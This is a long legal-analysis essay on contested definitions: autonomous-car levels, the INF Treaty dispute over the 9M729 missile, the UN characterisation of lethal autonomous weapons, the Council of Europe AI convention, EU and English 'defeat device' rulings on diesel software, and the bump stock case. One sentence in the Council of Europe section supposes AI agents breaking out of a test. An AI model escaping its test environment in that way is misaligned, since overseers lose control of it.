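Federal crash reporting also depends on the level. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has ordered companies to report certain crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window stops a maker from leaving out a crash because the system switched itself off shortly before impact, as Autopilot did about 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the Tahoe. A June 2025 amendment loosened the order so that companies no longer had to report a Level 2 crash merely because the car was towed. For Level 3 and above, they had to report any crash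 that caused more than $1,000 of property damage, which gave makers another reason to prefer the Level 2 label.

### One car under two definitions

In a hypothetical case, a company develops a car that can steer, brake and turn at junctions by itself. The law could define autonomy by what the car can do, or by how much supervision its maker says it needs.

| What happens | Defined by capability | Defined by stated supervision |
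|---|---|---|
| The company tests a prototype with a trained monitor | Disputed, because the prototype often makes mistakes | Not autonomous |
| It sells the car with an instruction to watch the road, and most owners go months without intervening | Probably autonomous | Not autonomous |
| It deletes the instruction and changes no software | No change | Autonomous from that day |
| Before that deletion, the car runs a stop sign while its owner looks for her phone | The company cites the crash as proof that the car wasn't capable, and the victim cites the months without trouble | Not autonomous, and the owner was driving |

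A definition based on capability needs a measure of reliability, and neither side will accept the other's. Without such a measure, a company can use its product's failure to argue that the law never applied. A definition based on stated supervision is much easier to apply, but the company can change the result by editing a manual. The one real advantage of this definition is that the owner can find out in advance whether she may look away from the road.

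The two definitions suit different purposes. A permit system exists to protect pedestrians and other drivers, who haven't seen the maker's instructions, so it should depend on what the car can do or what its maker is trying to make it do. California's new text comes close to this. The maker's stated requirement for supervision is a better starting point for dividing blame between owner and maker, if courts also ask whether the maker could expect people to supervise. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board has acknowledged that drivers can become complacent when an automated system seems highly reliable. If so, drivers become less likely to follow the instruction to watch the road as the car improves, and a maker that has logged 23 strikeouts from one driver in three months can hardly claim it was unaware of the problem.

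## Arms treaties with no court: cruise missiles, drones and autonomous weapons

In January 2019 Russia's defence ministry invited foreign military attachés to an exhibition centre near Moscow to see the launcher of the 9M729 cruise missile. An officer told them the missile could fly 480 kilometres. A treaty with the United States banned such missiles with a range of 500 kilometres or more, and the United States had said for years that this one flew much further. American officials stayed away, saying that nobody can judge a missile's range from a parked launcher. The treaty ended that August. No court or arbitrator had ever examined the missile, because the two governments had never agreed to let one do so.

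### What the INF Treaty covered

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift "over most of its flight path", which means it flies on wings (Reagan Library, 1987). It banned ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered a weapon and had a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Despite the treaty's name, the ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, but it did not cover missiles fired from ships or aircraft.

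The treaty also specified how to measure range. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in tests, which the other side could often observe. A new cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, a figure the maker knows much better than anyone else.

The treaty also named the existing missiles that each side had to destroy, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists them. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and nobody had disputed which missiles were SS-20s. The later disputes were all about things that weren't on the list. Inspections had ended by then, because the treaty allowed them for only thirteen years, until 2001.

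### The 9M729

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the US State Department reported every year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The US government didn't name the missile publicly until late 2017. Explaining the charge a year later, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

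Article VII of the treaty shows why Russia might have tested the missile this way. A cruise missile that was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode" did not count as ground-launched just because it was fired from a fixed test launcher on land. Russia could therefore present the long flights as tests of a missile for ships, and the short ones as tests of a legal missile for the army. But if Coats was right about the flights, the treaty's text doesn't support this defense. The exception didn't cover a missile meant for use on land, and range depended on how far the missile could fly with full tanks, even if its flights from the mobile launcher were short.

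Russia replied that the 9M729 was an improved version of a legal missile with a range of 490 kilometres, and that a heavier warhead had cut this to 480. If that was true, Russia had complied, since the treaty allowed missiles designed to stay just under its 500-kilometre limit.

So the two governments didn't really disagree about the wording. They agreed on the number and how to measure it, but they disputed a fact that neither would let the other establish. Even a rule with a numerical threshold needs someone who is allowed to take the measurement. The United States kept its evidence secret, presumably to protect its sources, and Russia offered a display instead of a flight. The American account is more likely to be right, since the other NATO members endorsed it in 2018, but outsiders had to take it largely on trust.

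### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of breaking the same treaty with armed drones such as the Reaper. This was a good argument going by the treaty's definition alone, because a Reaper is unmanned, has an engine and wings, carries weapons, takes off from land and can fly well over 500 kilometres.

The United States answered that a missile makes only one flight, while a drone returns and uses a runway instead of a launcher. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile doesn't mention one-way flight or launchers, but the American reading was still the better one for the Reaper because other parts of the treaty support it. The treaty measured range from "the point of launch to the point of impact", which makes little sense for an aircraft that lands, and its limits and inspections covered launchers as well as missiles. Russia also weakened its own argument by developing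 armed drones.

The one-way attack drones that Russia began firing at Ukraine in 2022 would have been banned as cruise missiles under both the American and the Russian readings of the INF Treaty, had it still been in force. They have wings and a small engine, launch from a rack on the ground, fly well over 500 kilometres and blow up on arrival.

The second counter-charge concerned the Mk 41, a set of launch cells that American warships use for several kinds of missile, including Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty didn't restrict the Mk 41 at sea, but the United States had also installed the cells at a missile-defence base in Romania and was building another such base in Poland. The treaty banned any launcher "for launching a GLCM", a ground-launched cruise missile, and it listed the land-based Tomahawk among the missiles to be destroyed.

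The two sides disagreed about the word "for". Russia took it to cover a launcher that could fire a cruise missile. The United States replied that the base in Romania held only defensive interceptors, lacked the software and equipment to fire anything else, and had never launched a cruise missile from the ground. (Makers of "autonomous" cars have the same argument about capability and design.) The treaty's other rules on launchers favour the American side, because they depend on what a launcher has contained, launched or been tested with. A Tomahawk fired from a ship didn't count, because it wasn't a ground-launched missile.

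That was a narrow win on the wording, and Russia could not check the software. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on a Californian island, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said this launcher differed from the one in Romania. Had the treaty still been in force, the test would have counted under Article VII against all launchers "of that type", but the treaty's list of definitions doesn't include "type".

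Russia also objected to the ballistic missiles that the United States used as targets for its interceptors. This seems to be its weakest complaint, because Article VII allowed the use of rockets to test other objects, within limits.

### A commission that could only meet

The treaty did set up a body for such arguments, the Special Verification Commission. Under the treaty, the two sides "shall meet" there to resolve questions about compliance if either asks. The commission consisted of the two governments, with no neutral member, no deadline and no power to decide anything. It met over these disputes in November 2016 and December 2017, but neither side changed its view.

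Leaving the treaty was easier than settling a dispute under it. Article XV let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it "decides" that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, so each party judged for itself whether it could leave. The United States gave notice in February 2019, Russia suspended its participation at once, and the treaty ended on 2 August. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned.

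It isn't clear that a court would have saved the treaty. Washington also wanted to counter missiles in China, which had never joined, and Russian leaders had complained about the treaty for years. States can also leave a treaty after a court rules, as Japan left the whaling convention after a ruling on its research programme. A tribunal could have ruled on the drones and the launcher, where the facts were mostly public and the dispute was about the treaty's wording. The missile would have been harder to rule on, because both sides would have had to show a judge secret information.

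### The UN group's definition of an autonomous weapon

Negotiators are now drafting definitions for weapons that choose their own targets, again with no court to interpret them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted by consensus a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's description of such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, and it must do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

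Aurel Sari, the legal scholar who wrote the article, concentrates on the first phrase. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which left out a weather station that supplies a missile battery with data, since the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that hits it may change from one attack to the next, and the word "capable" could cover any part that might contribute. States might then have to legally review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

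The other words leave at least as much room for argument:

- **Identify** could mean recognising what something is, or merely detecting it. A landmine detects a footstep but doesn't recognise a soldier.
- **Select** could mean choosing a kind of target or choosing this particular one. If an officer orders a weapon to attack any radar of a certain model, the officer has chosen the kind and the weapon chooses the radar.
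- **Engage** could begin when someone launches the weapon, or when the weapon dives at its target an hour later.
- **Intervention** could mean approving each strike, or having an operator who watches and could stop it.

The law of war offers some help in defining "select". Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the thing a sensor has found is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". According to GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft took the same position, stating that a system still counted as autonomous if a human had set the parameters of its targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further and treats searching, detecting and tracking as parts of selection, as Lieber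 Institute's *The Future of Warfare* notes.

The wording on intervention has become looser. The December draft referred to human intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. A 2012 US directive, which Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* calls the origin of the most common definition, covers weapons that act "without further intervention" once activated. The word "further" shows that switching the weapon on doesn't count as intervention. The September text has neither phrase, so a government could argue that the soldier who launched a drone, or who watched its camera, had intervened. That reading is weak because it would leave almost no weapon in the category, but a government accused of an unlawful strike may have no better argument.

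| Existing weapon | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Out, because it identifies nothing | In, because no human acts when it goes off |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically | Out, because the crew can stop it and its targets are objects | In, because it can fire unaided and could kill a pilot |
| Munition that circles an area looking for radar signals | Out, because a human chose the kind of target | In, because the munition chose the radar |
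| Missile that a soldier locks on to a tank | Out | Out, unless it can find another target after losing the first |
| Drone that flies the last stretch to a target its operator picked | Out | Out, unless it has a mode in which it picks for itself |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Out | Possibly in, as a component, if it also feeds an autonomous weapon |

Published opinion is similarly divided. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts mines among today's autonomous weapons. At the other extreme, China proposed in 2018 that such a weapon must be able to learn by itself and exceed human expectations. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* points out that no existing weapon fits that definition, so a ban based on it would not cover any weapon that exists today. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute,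 concluded that an earlier draft would not cover targeting software. That conclusion is less safe now that components no longer have to be functionally integrated.

A government can also argue that the reference to loss of life excludes its weapon, because the weapon targets radars and not people. The December draft had ruled out this argument by stating that a weapon could still fit the description even if it could be used without killing. The September text probably covers such a weapon through the word "capable", because a munition that destroys a radar can easily kill the crew.

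These choices matter because every later rule in the report applies only to weapons inside the definition. Before the final session, the ICRC asked states, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), not to weaken or narrow the draft definition. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That rule would exclude a bus carrying troops, which may be full of civilians a few hours later. It would also make some arguments about "select" less important, because a mistaken choice among warships is less likely to kill civilians.

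### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark words that states haven't agreed on. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though few people seemed to know what that was. It became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half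 past three both phrases were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. The majority answered that the laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Løvold thinks states that want rules will have to look for them elsewhere.

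Russia may have gained less than it seems by changing the verb to "elaborate". In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal that Russia sponsored, and the committee produced a treaty. A state that wants binding rules can cite that precedent in 2027. The noun matters more, because the cybercrime committee was told to write a convention, while this group may write any "instrument". The new mandate goes further than the old one, which, according to United Nations (2025), was only to formulate "a set of elements". But every draft kept the words "by consensus", so each state still has a veto.

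Agreement on the text might not end the argument over its meaning either. At the September session Türkiye said it would join the consensus "on the clear understanding" of certain points about the elements, according to a United Nations transcript. Statements like this are easy to make and become evidence later. If an autonomous drone then killed the passengers on a bus, its owner could say that an operator had approved the strike, and only the owner would have the logs. The CCW has no clause that sends such disputes to a court.

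### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI in general. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after the signing, it had not taken effect.

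Article 2 of the convention defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the EU's AI Act, including the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs, but it doesn't require the system to be autonomous. Its second sentence states only that systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness, so a company or government can't avoid the definition by arguing that a human was in control.

The convention doesn't cover national defence, so an autonomous weapon can be an AI system under Article 2 and still fall outside the treaty. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A similar clause might have been written for AI agents that break out of a test, though this one protects rights and not computer networks as such.

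Under Article 29, parties that disagree about any of this must negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice, including the conference of the parties. The conference can help them reach a friendly settlement but can't impose one. The convention's explanatory report lets each party specify the definition further in its own law, provided it doesn't narrow the scope. One country could therefore keep to a "clarification" that software made of hand-written rules is not AI, while its neighbour regulated the same program.

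## The emissions "defeat device" in EU courts

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that cheated emissions tests, according to AFP's *EU court finds against 'Dieselgate' car firms* (2020). An EU regulation adopted in 2007 already banned "defeat devices". Unlike with Russia's 9M729 missile, whose range outsiders couldn't measure, anyone could buy one of these cars and test its exhaust, so the carmakers argued mainly about what the ban's words meant.

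### How the software recognised a test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which pollute the air. An exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) valve can reduce these emissions by sending part of the exhaust back into the engine. The wider the valve opens, the less NOx the car emits, but the recirculated gas leaves soot and reduces performance.

To get a new model approved, a carmaker had to put it through a fixed laboratory test. The car repeated a cycle of town driving four times and then did one cycle of faster driving, at set speeds and temperatures. Hardly anyone drives like that on a road, so software could detect the test by monitoring speed and other readings. The software opened the valve wide during the test and narrowed it in ordinary driving.

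French investigators tested cars made by "Company X", widely understood to be Volkswagen. Some emitted between 2 and 3.6 times as much NOx as in their approval tests, according to the judgment's Danish text in MRF's *EU-Domstolens dom af 17. december 2020* (2020). A court-appointed expert concluded that the cars wouldn't have won approval without the software. He found that if the valve had worked on the road as it did in the test, the cars would have emitted far less NOx but performed worse and needed more maintenance.

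### The definition and its exceptions

Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as "any element of design" that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emission control system. To meet the definition, the element must also reduce that system's effectiveness in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use".

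This is most naturally read as a definition by effect. The word "purpose" refers to adjusting the pollution controls, not to deceiving a regulator. The standard of comparison is normal driving, which a manufacturer can't change by rewriting its manual.

Article 5(2) bans defeat devices, with three exceptions. The first allows a device needed to protect the engine "against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle". The second covers devices that operate only while the engine is starting. The third covers devices that operate mostly in conditions included in the approval tests, so that their effect would show up in the results.

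### The 2020 judgment: software and soot

Magistrates in Paris were investigating Company X for deceiving buyers, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the regulation's definition of "defeat device" covered. In C-693/18, the Court took "element of design" in its ordinary sense, as an object made to be part of a working whole. Because the regulation covers "any" such element, the Court included electronics and the software that controls them. The Court's *Order of the Court (Seventh Chamber) of 6 May 2021* (2021) repeats the official English wording, under which software qualifies if it "acts on the operation of the emission control system" and makes that system less effective.

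Company X also argued that an "emission control system" meant equipment that cleans exhaust after the engine has produced it, which would have excluded the EGR valve. The Court rejected this because the regulation limits what leaves the tailpipe and doesn't prescribe how manufacturers meet that limit. It also made no difference that the company's cars occasionally ran clean on the road, when a driver happened to reproduce the test conditions.

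The company's remaining defence was that a narrower valve opening kept the engine from clogging with soot. The Court held that an accident is sudden and unforeseen, and that damage, "dégât" in French, generally has a violent or sudden cause. Clogging and ageing are foreseeable results of normal use. The Court reasoned that if makers could fit defeat devices just to prevent them, the ban would be meaningless. Only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard during driving can justify a device.

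Company X objected that criminal liability shouldn't depend on interpreting this regulation. The Court replied that the regulation itself creates no criminal penalties, so the objection gave it no reason to refuse to answer the magistrates. An American court might have taken the objection more seriously, since the rule of lenity can narrow a definition that has both civil and criminal consequences.

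### The 2022 judgments: the temperature window

The German approval authority made Volkswagen remove the software's test-switching function. The resulting update did so but left a "temperature window" in place, according to an Austrian judgment published by JUSLINE. GSMB Invest, an Austrian company that had bought a Volkswagen Caddy in 2011, sued to annul the sale. After a 2017 update, its car fully recirculated exhaust only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres. Outside those limits, the recirculation rate gradually fell to zero.

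This software responded to the weather and altitude rather than to signs of a test, so it was harder to call cheating. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union still held that it was a defeat device. The Court read "normal" use as real driving conditions that are usual in the EU, which include cold days and mountain roads. It also cited a related regulation that requires makers to show that their exhaust treatment warms up within 400 seconds of a start at −7 °C, so lawmakers had evidently expected cars to be driven in the cold.

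The dealer, Auto Krainer, said the sensor measured air entering the engine, which is about 5 °C warmer than the air outside. On that account, full recirculation continued down to 10 °C outside, just below Germany's annual average of 10.4 °C. The Court left the facts to the Austrian judge. But a 10 °C threshold doesn't help the dealer much, because a country with that average has many colder days.

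The dealer and the German government had a better argument on engine protection. They said soot can jam the EGR valve without warning, and a driver who loses power while overtaking may crash. The Court accepted that such a danger could qualify if the Austrian court found it immediate and serious enough, but set two limits. First, a device is "needed" only if no other technical solution, whatever its cost, could have avoided the danger when the authority approved the car or device. Second, a device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions can't qualify at all, because the Court reasoned that the ban "could, in practice, be applied less frequently than that exception" if it did.

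The Court derived the second limit from the regulation's aim of reducing NOx, while acknowledging that the text of Article 5(2)(a) "does not formally impose any further conditions". This limit is useful in a dispute because a judge can apply it with weather records and a map, without deciding how quickly soot blocks a valve.

According to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022), Volkswagen said the ruling confirmed that its software was legal, presumably because the Court had left open a possible exception for immediate dangers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), the Court held in a companion case that a prohibited device is not a minor defect, so EU law doesn't in principle prevent a buyer from cancelling the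 sale.

### What buyers can claim

In C-100/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) held that vehicle approval rules protect individual buyers. Member states must give buyers a right to compensation from the manufacturer if an unlawful device has caused them damage. According to Bion, in *EU law protects special interests of purchaser of a motor vehicle*, national law sets the details, but it can't make adequate compensation excessively difficult to obtain, and buyers shouldn't be unjustly enriched.

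In August 2025 the Court ruled that a state may deduct the value of the owner's use of the car from that compensation and cap the award at 15 per cent of the purchase price, provided that what remains is adequate for the loss. The Court also held that official approval of the car is no defence (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability for an unlawful*, 2025). Stempel reported that Volkswagen expected little effect because only a few diesel cases were still before German courts.

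Two further requests concern a real ambiguity in the definition. Some diesels have both an EGR valve and a second system that treats the exhaust afterwards. If the valve narrows in the cold and the second system compensates, a maker can argue that the emission control system as a whole has lost no effectiveness. The wording gives this argument some support, because a defeat device need only adjust "any part" of the system but must reduce the effectiveness of the system itself. An Austrian court in Steyr has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about this in *Case C-43/26, Volkswagen* (2026).

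The other request, C-732/25, reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in November 2025 and also raises the question of what each party must allege. A buyer can show that a car has a temperature window, but the maker has the data on how the two systems work together. If the buyer had to plead the combined effect, many claims would fail for lack of information.

### The makers' replies

The carmakers' best textual argument concerns the word "damage". Beck (2020), in *Advocate General Sharpston's opinion on the lawfulness of 'defeat devices'*, criticised the advisory opinion that the Court later followed. Beck, who worked at a law firm involved in the litigation but not on client matters, pointed out that "damage or accident" offers two alternatives, and that damage, unlike an accident, can build up over years. He argued that the Advocate General, by requiring both to be sudden, had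 merged two words that the legislature kept apart. A reader replied below the article that the French word does suggest something sudden, and that exceptions should be read strictly anyway.

Beck seems to be right about the English word "damage". In *GSMB Invest* the Court conceded that the English and German words don't necessarily imply suddenness, and relied instead on a strict reading and the regulation's aim. The word "and" offered a better textual argument, because a device must be needed both to protect the engine and for the safe operation of the vehicle. Even if soot counts as damage, slow clogging rarely makes a car dangerous to drive.

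The makers could also argue that regulators had approved the cars. According to Auto Krainer, every maker of diesels in the same emissions class used a temperature window, and the German authority had found this one permissible. This is a poor defence of the original software, because it would protect the makers that hid their devices best. It is a much fairer defence of the window in the update, which the authority had reviewed. The Court has been more generous to companies that relied on an official text, such as the Romanian firms that kept their state aid after a mistranslation, but the wording in that case was clear. The carmakers had relied on an official's view of a word that was open to interpretation.

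The third complaint is hindsight. The law firm Sidley reports in *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) that the EU definition is nearly identical to an American one about fifty years old. American regulators treat soot as a threat to engines, and makers routinely rely on the engine-protection exception when they certify diesels. Sidley thinks many makers assumed that the EU exception meant the same, and objects to "moving those goalposts decades later". The objection has some merit, particularly for the most-of-the-year limit, which no engineer could have found in the regulation. But the American exception for protecting a vehicle "against damage or accident" lacks the European requirement of safe operation, so makers had some warning that the EU exception was narrower.

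### The American duty to disclose

US rules split the definition into two steps. An "auxiliary emission control device" is any element of design that senses a parameter to adjust the pollution controls. It is a defeat device only if it makes those controls less effective in normal use and no exception applies. A maker seeking certification must list every auxiliary device and state what it senses and controls. If a device makes the pollution controls less effective, the maker must also justify it and explain why it isn't a defeat device.

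In January 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary devices in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups. The agency was still investigating whether any of them was a defeat device, but it could already allege non-disclosure by comparing the software in the car with the list in the application. It didn't have to establish why an engineer wrote the code, how much NOx it added or whether soot justified it. Fiat Chrysler settled in 2019 while denying any deliberate scheme to cheat.

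Disclosure also commits the maker to an explanation before it has a reason to improve it. A company that described a temperature window as protection against soot when it applied for approval would find it hard to claim after a lawsuit that the window prevented fires. EU law imposed a narrower disclosure duty when these cars were approved. Makers had to tell the authority how exhaust recirculation worked, including at low temperatures. In 2016, the EU extended the duty to auxiliary strategies generally.

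### The same words in an English court

The regulation became part of British law, but English courts no longer have to follow EU judgments given after Brexit. On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on claims by about 1.6 million people against carmakers including Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. It read Article 3(10) much more narrowly than the EU court had and rejected most of the allegations.

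According to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a press summary, a defeat device must sense some parameter of the test and operate with the purpose of making the controls work better when it senses one. Showing that a device made them less effective on the road is not enough. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) quotes the judge, Sara Cockerill, as requiring an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose". Applied to four kinds of software, the last two of them hypothetical, the readings give these results:

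| What the software does | EU Court's reading | High Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the laboratory test and opens the valve wider | Defeat device | Defeat device |
| Recirculates fully only between 15 and 33 °C | Defeat device | Not one, unless the maker designed the window around the test |
| Recirculates fully for 20 minutes, about the length of the test | Defeat device, because longer journeys are normal | Defeat device, if the maker chose 20 minutes because of the test |
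| Reduces recirculation only below −25 °C | Probably not one, because such cold is unusual in the EU | Not one |

The High Court's reading has a practical advantage. Modern engines constantly adjust their pollution controls, and if the definition covers most adjustments, courts must rely on the exceptions to separate good engineering from bad. The parties had also agreed that the cars didn't have to meet the emission limits outside the test, so poorer performance on the road wasn't unlawful in itself. The EU Court had started from the opposite premise, that cars must comply in normal use. That premise fits Article 5(1) better, since it requires makers to build cars that can comply "in normal use". The EU Court's reading also fits the grammar of Article 3(10) better, because the purpose mentioned there is to adjust the controls. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reported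 that Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals on the few allegations that succeeded.

The definition by effect held up in the EU Court because the judges did not have to decide why Volkswagen had chosen 15 °C. Once the English High Court required a purpose connected with the test, carmakers could defend a temperature window by giving an engineering reason for it. Effect can also be hard to prove. The High Court found that a desktop analysis is usually insufficient without test data, and that no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory.

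The "normal use" baseline held up because manufacturers couldn't narrow it to laboratory conditions. But "normal" is still open to argument. The High Court took it to mean conditions that drivers meet commonly and regularly, and found that some of the disputed devices operated only outside those conditions.

Both courts kept the narrow reading of the engine-protection exception. Cockerill also required an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard on the road, and placed the burden of proving that risk on the manufacturer, which knows why it fitted the device.

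## Machine guns, gun kits and autodialers in the US Supreme Court

The EU's emissions rule covers software based on its effect on a car's exhaust. The US Congress has sometimes defined a machine instead by the mechanism that made it dangerous at the time. The Supreme Court read two such definitions strictly, in 2021 and 2024, and newer products fell outside both. In 2025 it read a looser word, "weapon", to cover a kit of unassembled parts.

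### The trigger and the bump stock

Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, a weapon is a machine gun if "a single function of the trigger" makes it fire two or more shots "automatically", without manual reloading. A semi-automatic rifle isn't a machine gun because, although it loads the next cartridge by itself, the shooter must release and press the trigger again for every shot.

A bump stock speeds this up. It replaces the part of the rifle held against the shoulder with a plastic casing in which the rest of the rifle can slide. The shooter keeps one finger still on a ledge and pushes the barrel forward with the other hand. Each shot's recoil drives the rifle back, away from the finger, and the trigger resets. The forward push then presses the trigger against the finger again, and the rifle fires. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute. An ordinary person can fire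 about 60 without one, and the army's M16 fires 700 to 950 on automatic.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. It said so again in April 2017. That October a gunman using bump stocks fired into a festival crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding over 500. Members of Congress proposed bans within days, but none passed. In 2018 ATF issued a rule classifying bump stocks as machine guns. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, or they risked prosecution. Michael Cargill surrendered two under protest and sued.

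In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court sided with Cargill by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Clarence Thomas interpreted the "function" of a trigger as the movement that sets off the firing mechanism. He used diagrams of the inside of an AR-15 to show that the trigger releases the hammer once and must reset before it can do so again. A bump stock shortens the time between shots, but the trigger must still reset and function again for each one.

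ATF also weakened its own case. Its rule defined a single function as one pull of the trigger "and analogous motions", and ATF conceded that pushing the rifle forward onto a stationary finger was such a motion. Every bump is a new function under that definition. People can also bump-fire an ordinary rifle without an accessory by hooking the trigger finger through a belt loop. ATF's reasoning seemed to make that rifle a machine gun too, which ATF denied.

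Thomas added that the rifle doesn't fire "automatically", because the shooter must maintain the right forward pressure, so repeated fire takes a single function of the trigger "and then some". ATF had already accepted this reasoning for an old shotgun, the Ithaca Model 37, which fires repeatedly if the user holds down the trigger and works the pump.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that what matters about a trigger is what it lets the shooter do. With a bump stock, one pull starts a burst that lasts as long as the shooter keeps pushing the gun forward, much as an M16 fires until the shooter stops pressing the trigger. She had good historical evidence for her reading of "single function of the trigger". The president of the National Rifle Association proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934 and treated it as meaning "a single pull of the trigger". When asked for evidence that anyone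 in 1934 took it to mean the gun's internal mechanics, Cargill's lawyer had none.

This evidence helps her less than it first appears to. The same witness explained that a pistol isn't a machine gun because its user must release the trigger and pull it again, and a bump stock also makes the trigger release and re-engage. But her point about "automatically" is strong. The majority answers that pressing an M16's trigger is the trigger's function, while pushing a barrel is something extra. That fits the grammar, but it makes a gun's classification depend heavily on which hand applies the pressure.

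The two readings also differ on other devices:

| Device | Majority's reading | Dissent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| M16 on automatic | Machine gun | Machine gun |
| Ordinary rifle fired from a belt loop | Not one | Not one, because the shooter's own strength and skill control the recoil |
| Bump stock that relies on the shooter's push | Not one | Machine gun |
| Bump stock with a spring that does the pushing | Left open | Machine gun |
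| Switch that starts a motor, which works the original trigger | Probably a machine gun, if the switch counts as the trigger | Machine gun |
| "Forced reset" trigger, which pushes itself back against the finger | Left open, and Cargill's lawyer called it one of the "harder cases" | Machine gun |

### What ATF's reversal cost

ATF argued that the narrow reading would make the machine-gun law easy to evade. Thomas replied that this argument was hard to accept from an agency that had itself held the narrow reading for almost a decade. The old letters didn't bind ATF, and Sotomayor noted that the agency had long classed other rapid-fire devices as machine guns, including a spring-driven bump stock. But neither the statute nor the device had changed between April 2017 and the new rule. Because the shooting had happened in between, the new reading looked like a response to the deaths rather than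 to the text.

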